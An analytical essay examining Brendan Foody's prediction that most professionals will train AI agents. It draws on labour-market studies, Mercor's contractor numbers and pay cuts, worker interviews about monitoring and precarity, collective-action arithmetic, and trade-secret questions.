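His ratio would also be bad for workers if it held everywhere. Employees' pay is now about half of US GDP. If AI spending were three times as large as pay, pay could be at most a third of GDP, ignoring imports. If the economy grew 10 percent a year, it would be 61 percent larger after five years, and a third of that is about 54 percent of today's GDP. Total pay would hardly have risen, and almost all of the growth would have gone to something other than pay.

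### Which jobs can reinforcement learning take on?

Foody expects professionals in nearly every field to build RL environments. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tested how feasible this is for 894 US occupations. An AI model scored 17,951 work tasks. Any task that requires a human body got zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight questions, such as whether someone can verify the result and whether software can simulate the setting. The researchers then converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 5.5 becomes 50.

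Data entry keyers scored highest, at 71, and payroll clerks scored 66. Mid-level staff scored higher (36.7) than entry-level staff (33.6) or executives (26.8). Physicians, chief executives and musicians scored low compared with how much AI can already help them, because the results of their work are hard to grade or their surroundings are hard to simulate.

Clerical work is therefore the easiest to teach, and it is not what Foody means by high-end. The low scores for senior professionals could support him if they mean that laboratories need more experts to write rubrics. They could also mean that RL suits this work badly, in which case few companies will pay for the environments. The index doesn't show which explanation is right. It correlates strongly with an older measure of AI exposure across all tasks (0.88), but only weakly once the researchers leave out physical tasks (0.15). Neither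 measure alone is a reliable way to predict which office jobs will change.

### What has happened to employment so far

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also estimate that occupations one standard deviation higher on their index had 2.9 percent fewer job advertisements after ChatGPT's release than would otherwise be expected. The result is only suggestive (p = 0.085), and the slowdown seems to have begun in late 2024.

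The best data on young workers come from the payroll company ADP. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide displacement. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell 19 percent relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

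The losses were in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This fits Foody's view that models lack unwritten expertise. It is also a problem for his prediction, because people who never get a first job cannot acquire the judgment they are supposed to teach.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

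A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US covers white-collar workers of all ages. It found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, estimated a shortfall twice as large by extending the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 in a somewhat different group of industries.

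The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* is much more optimistic. In August 2026 US unemployment was 4.1 percent, lower than in almost 90 percent of months over the past half-century, and the gap in unemployment rates between 20- to 24-year-olds and everyone else was near its lowest in decades. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) cites The Economist's estimate that AI has created a million American jobs.

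These findings can all be true, because young people who cannot find work in exposed occupations may be taking jobs in others. So far the evidence favours Foody over those who predicted mass unemployment by now. But none of these studies measures how many people have moved into training AI, so they provide little evidence about his own prediction.

### How many people train AI now?

There seems to be no official count of professionals who train AI agents. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains that labour statistics can fail to fully capture work that new technologies create.

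Mercor had about 30,000 weekly contractors in May 2026. Even if all of them lived in the United States, which they do not, they would equal about 0.1 percent of the country's 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If the whole industry were ten times Mercor's size, the share would be about 1 percent.

A majority would be about 16 million people, though high-end professionals are a smaller group, so this figure only indicates the scale. To reach 16 million by October 2030, Mercor's active workforce would have to double about every six months from May 2026. Its sales have recently grown fast enough to double in about eight months, so six-month doubling is conceivable for a year or two but very unlikely to last more than four. Even at the spring's average payout of about $470 a week, 16 million contractors would cost around $390 billion a year.

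Most of the people in Foody's majority would therefore have to train agents as part of their ordinary jobs. Many professionals may well do some of this by 2030, as their employers give them agents to check and correct. Training agents is much less likely to become most professionals' main work, since companies would be paying for it to reduce the hours they need from those professionals.

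## Are experts training their own replacements?

Professionals who train agents may be helping to end the careers that qualified them to do it. Critics of Mercor make an argument that has four steps:

1. Expert data enables AI models to do tasks that only professionals could do before.
2. Once models can do those tasks, employers and clients need fewer professionals.
3. The experts who supply the data belong to those professions.
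4. They are therefore hastening their own displacement.

Foody accepts that expert data works, since Mercor sells it. In *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, Foody (2026) writes that a model can now learn "almost any task that can be clearly defined and scored". But he disputes that employers will need fewer people. Roytburg describes Foody's view as being that AI reallocates labour rather than eliminating it. Foody expects the new work to come from elastic demand and the training of agents.

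This reply only partly answers the objection. If a lawyer loses her practice and finds work training agents, AI has reallocated labour, as Foody expects, but it has also displaced her from law. And if demand for accounting is inelastic, as Foody suggests it may be, accountants who train models are probably reducing the need for accountants.

And elastic demand helps workers only if AI makes their work much cheaper. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that companies now use AI largely to cut costs, sometimes with tools barely better than the people they replace. With such tools, prices hardly fall and customers buy little more, but the worker still loses the job.

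Critics often combine three complaints: professionals lose their old jobs, the new work is insecure, and AI companies end up owning a profession's knowledge. Any one of these could be true without the others.

### Losing the old job

Many contractors had lost work to AI before they began training it. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, gives the fullest account, based on interviews with more than 30 data workers. One of them, Chris, drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until the company replaced him with ChatGPT. An online tutor lost his job to a chatbot. An illustrator, Lindsay, lost 85 percent of her work in a year and blames generative AI, though she cannot be sure of the cause.

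These people did not lose their old jobs because they trained AI, so the objection applies better to their colleagues who are still employed. A documentary-maker told one of Dzieza's interviewees that he was "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave".

Mercor contractors expressed more mixed views in interviews with The Wall Street Journal in January 2026, according to Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips, said she joked with friends that she was training AI to take her job. Sara Kubik, a lawyer, said the work had taught her "the limitations of AI". Both could be right about their own fields, but models' scores on APEX-Agents have risen sharply since Kubik spoke in January.

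Lora Kelley's New York Times article, which ran in Malaysia's The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), opens by describing Mercor as paying 30,000 people to help make their own and their colleagues' jobs obsolete. Foody disputes the assumption that training AI to do a job makes the job obsolete. Employment data so far do not settle the question, and nobody has measured whether a profession shrinks faster when more of its members train models.

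### Insecurity in the new one

Some contractors value the work, mostly for the pay. One told Olson that they would never make this much money again. Dzieza spoke to a playwright who earned $10,000 a month. A writer called Katya found her first Mercor project enjoyable and well paid.

But Mercor paused the project two days after Katya started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the income to rent an apartment. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes similar experiences in an essay excerpted by Longreads, writing that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026.

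Dzieza traces much of this instability to the way AI labs buy data. A lab might find that its model is weak at chemistry and ask a company such as Mercor for chemists. The chemists produce a batch of tasks, then wait while the lab sees whether the data helped. The lab may then ask for something slightly different that takes longer. The data company has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or tells people to work faster. The lab may also decide that it now needs only organic chemists, or none at all.

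Mercor told Dzieza that this is project-based contract work that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. It also says it gives as much notice as it can when projects change. This is a reasonable defence of a side job but a poor one of Foody's larger prediction, because people who earn their living by training agents will need the steady income of a full-time job.

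Mercor describes the hours as flexible. A spokesperson said some contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). But Dzieza's interviewees often could not choose when they worked. Managers announced new tasks in the evening, and people dropped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, described shouting at her child while she tried to fit in more hours before bed.

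#### Monitoring

Mercor requires contractors to install Insightful, which tracks their computer activity. According to Dzieza, Mercor can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive, and a few minutes without typing can trigger a message asking whether the person was working.

Data companies say they need such software to count hours and to stop contractors from using AI, which would spoil the human data they sell. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI. But pressure to work faster can lead contractors to cheat. A retail expert told Dzieza that Mercor cut the target time for her tasks from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful and asked chatbots to help her write the tasks.

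Chris turned it off for a different reason. He feared being fired if he exceeded the target time, so he finished the work unpaid. Someone paid for three and a half hours of a five-hour task earns 30 percent less per hour than the advertised rate. At Mercor's average of $90 an hour, that would be $63.

#### The pay cut from $21 to $16

In November 2025 Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to a new project that paid $16. Lindsay, who had worked on the first project, told Dzieza that the job was exactly the same.

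Mercor's stated reason was that the new project offered "steadier task volumes" and higher limits on weekly hours, according to AI Productivity's *Mercor's $10B Business*. A contractor would have to work 52.5 hours at $16 an hour to earn what 40 hours had paid at $21 (40 × 21 / 16). The new rate was also below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at $16 if they wished.

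Foody usually talks about expert work, not tagging videos, so this case is weak evidence of what lawyers or doctors can expect. But nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed reported that pay fell, demands rose and deadlines tightened as projects went on. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first, although the tasks had become harder. Yet Mercor's average rate has risen slightly since October 2025. The average could rise even as rates fall within projects if Mercor is adding new projects in better-paid fields.

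Dzieza's interviews are good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often they happen. The thirty people interviewed equal about 0.1 percent of Mercor's weekly workforce, and some of them worked for other companies. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Lawsuits may produce better evidence. In the six months before Dzieza's report, workers filed three class actions against Mercor, alleging that it controls them like employees but classifies them as independent contractors, who get no overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits.

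#### When the model has learned the task

A linguist told Dzieza that he had steady work writing rubrics for a year. Late in 2025, the models became harder to stump, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The same happened to everyone else on the project, and the project ended. When he spoke to Dzieza, he had been out of work for five months, and the new listings were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

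All 100 experts in Foody's project came back for harder tasks. The linguist got no such tasks, perhaps because the client had enough linguistics data.

Foody is mostly talking about the number of training jobs, while the linguist's problem is how long each one lasts. If there are a million training jobs at any time and each lasts six months, two million people will start and lose one each year. Foody told Olson that Mercor plans to grow its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Growth of three orders of magnitude would bring it to 30 million people but would not make any of those jobs more secure.

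### Why refusing does not help one person

Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who lost his job in 2024, critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor. Tangermann quotes his explanation to the Journal: "I didn't invent AI and I'm not going to uninvent it." He said the technology would continue even if he stopped.

An invented example shows why this is persuasive. Suppose a profession has 100,000 members, and each member who spends 100 hours training a model lowers the profession's total future income by $1 million, or $10 per member. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing for financial advisers that pays up to $150 an hour. At that top rate, the trainer earns $15,000 for the 100 hours.

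| Members who train the model | Net result for each trainer | Net result for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$14,990 | −$10 |
| 1,000 | +$5,000 | −$10,000 |
| 2,000 | −$5,000 | −$20,000 |

With 2,000 trainers, every member is worse off than if nobody had taken part. But a trainer who drops out gives up $15,000 and saves only $10. Each member does better by accepting the work, whatever the rest do, because almost all of the cost falls on others. Dropping out may not even save the $10, because Mercor can hire someone else.

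Valdes-Dapena is therefore probably right that his refusal would change nothing. But the training could still do harm, because thousands of people can reason as he does, and their combined decisions may change a great deal. His reasoning is also weaker for rare experts. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports that Mercor's rival Surge AI offers startup chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour, and that rate suggests they are hard to replace.

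The example assumes that training a model reduces the profession's income. If demand is elastic enough, training could instead raise income, and professionals would have no reason to refuse. Clients also gain from cheaper work, so a loss to the profession is not necessarily a loss to society.

Outsource Accelerator reports that contractors such as Kubik face criticism from peers who accuse them of helping AI take jobs. This might discourage some people, but most of the work is confidential, and Chris told Dzieza that he knows award-winning producers and directors who do it without telling anyone.

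### Could professionals refuse together?

A union could solve the problem in principle by refusing on behalf of everyone or setting a minimum price. But data workers are hard to organise. Confidentiality agreements forbid them from describing their projects in any detail, and on the $16 project Mercor disabled direct messages between workers. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, told Dzieza that Uber drivers are in a better position because they have to be in a particular city. If data workers in one place won higher pay, companies could recruit elsewhere.

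The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan takes a much darker view in a piece quoted in Fong's *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism* (2026). Nolan argues that AI is shrinking the part of the economy in which unions can help people, and that this part will eventually be "too small to matter to most humans". He lists writers, architects, lawyers, scientists and teachers among those at risk, and admits he has no solution.

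Fong replies that Nolan mistakes white-collar workers for the whole labour movement. Professional and related occupations account for 25.7 percent of US employees, and 14.7 percent of those workers belong to a union. If AI eliminated 30 percent of their jobs today, unions would lose 1.65 million members, and the unionised share of all employees would fall from 10 to 8.9 percent. Fong calls this bad but not the end of organised labour.

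His arithmetic is right if the displaced professionals all find non-union jobs. If they found no jobs, the union share would be 9.6 percent, because the workforce would shrink too. Union membership is the better measure, and it would fall by about 11 percent either way.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI will destroy unions, but it offers little comfort to professionals, since Fong's own scenario eliminates about 11 million of their jobs. Unions could also lose bargaining power before they lose members, because a strike hurts an employer less when its AI agents can do the strikers' work.

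Acemoglu proposed another approach to Dzieza, in which union-like organisations would own their members' data collectively and stop companies from playing sellers off against each other. In the invented example, such an organisation would have to charge $10,000 an hour to cover the profession's losses, which is $1 million divided by 100 hours. Laboratories might refuse to pay that, or find professionals who had not joined. The organisation would therefore need most of the world's qualified people as members, or a law that gave it control of the data.

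### Who owns what an expert knows?

Experts who train a model keep their skill, but it becomes less rare. In remarks to The New York Times reproduced by MIT News, the economist Danielle Li said that workers are paid for that rarity and that AI "allows the skill to live outside of people". She expects this to hurt experienced workers. Employment data do not yet show such harm, perhaps because much of what these workers know is still unwritten, but Mercor pays them to write it down.

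Professionals have always passed on their knowledge by writing textbooks and training juniors. But a junior takes years to train, joins the profession and can serve only so many clients, while a company that owns a model can run thousands of copies at once. The expert has consented and received a fee, but signs away the rights to the work. Foody argues that society pays only once to teach a model a task, which also means that the expert is paid only once, however often the model uses the work.

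Experts sometimes have knowledge that they have no right to sell. Rocket Lawyer's *Can former employees or contractors use what they learned at my business?* explains that former employees and contractors can usually use their general skills and experience, but not a company's trade secrets. A financial adviser may therefore teach a model how to plan withdrawals in retirement, but may not hand over an employer's confidential client files or pricing model. Signing Mercor's contract does not change this, because people cannot sign away rights that belong to their employer.

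Many cases are less clear, such as a checklist that an adviser developed over ten years at one firm. According to Slashdot's summary of a Bloomberg report, Foody acknowledged at a conference around the end of October 2025 that trade secrets could be compromised, given the amount of work that contractors submit. An expert may not notice when they are drawing on a former employer's method rather than general skill, and Mercor cannot easily check without knowing the employer's secrets.

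The problem is greatest for knowledge of how a particular company does its work, which Foody now considers the most valuable kind. The simplest legal solution is for the company to train its own agents. But its employees would then probably have to teach the agents as part of their normal duties, and could find it hard to refuse. They would face the same risk of replacement as Mercor's contractors, but would probably receive only their normal salary instead of the contractors' $150 an hour.

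### From single tasks to whole workplaces

Mercor took this further in July 2026 by buying Deeptune. Foody writes that Deeptune has recreated hundreds of business applications, from spreadsheets to the customer-management program Salesforce. In these copies, agents can practise on tasks from Mercor's experts, with messy documents, old software and no obvious next step. Foody says agents lack this experience and therefore fail at tasks an entry-level employee could handle.

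Experts fill these simulated workplaces with documents by acting out business projects, as they did for APEX-Agents. One team might play a mining company deciding whether to build data centres. According to Dzieza, Mercor calls this world-building, and one worker described spending several 16-hour days on it. References to a "Management Consulting World No. 133" suggest that Mercor has built many such worlds.

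Simulated workplaces strengthen the argument that experts are training their replacements. Even when a model can write a memo, a person still has to find the right files, notice that two of them conflict and ask a colleague which is correct. Simulations can train agents to do these things too, including some of the work with other people that Foody expects to be automated last. It is uncertain how well this training carries over to real companies, because invented colleagues and documents leave out much of what makes office work difficult.

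Foody expects every large company to need such environments for its own agents. A company that built one would own a detailed record of how its staff did their jobs, and could keep using it after they left.
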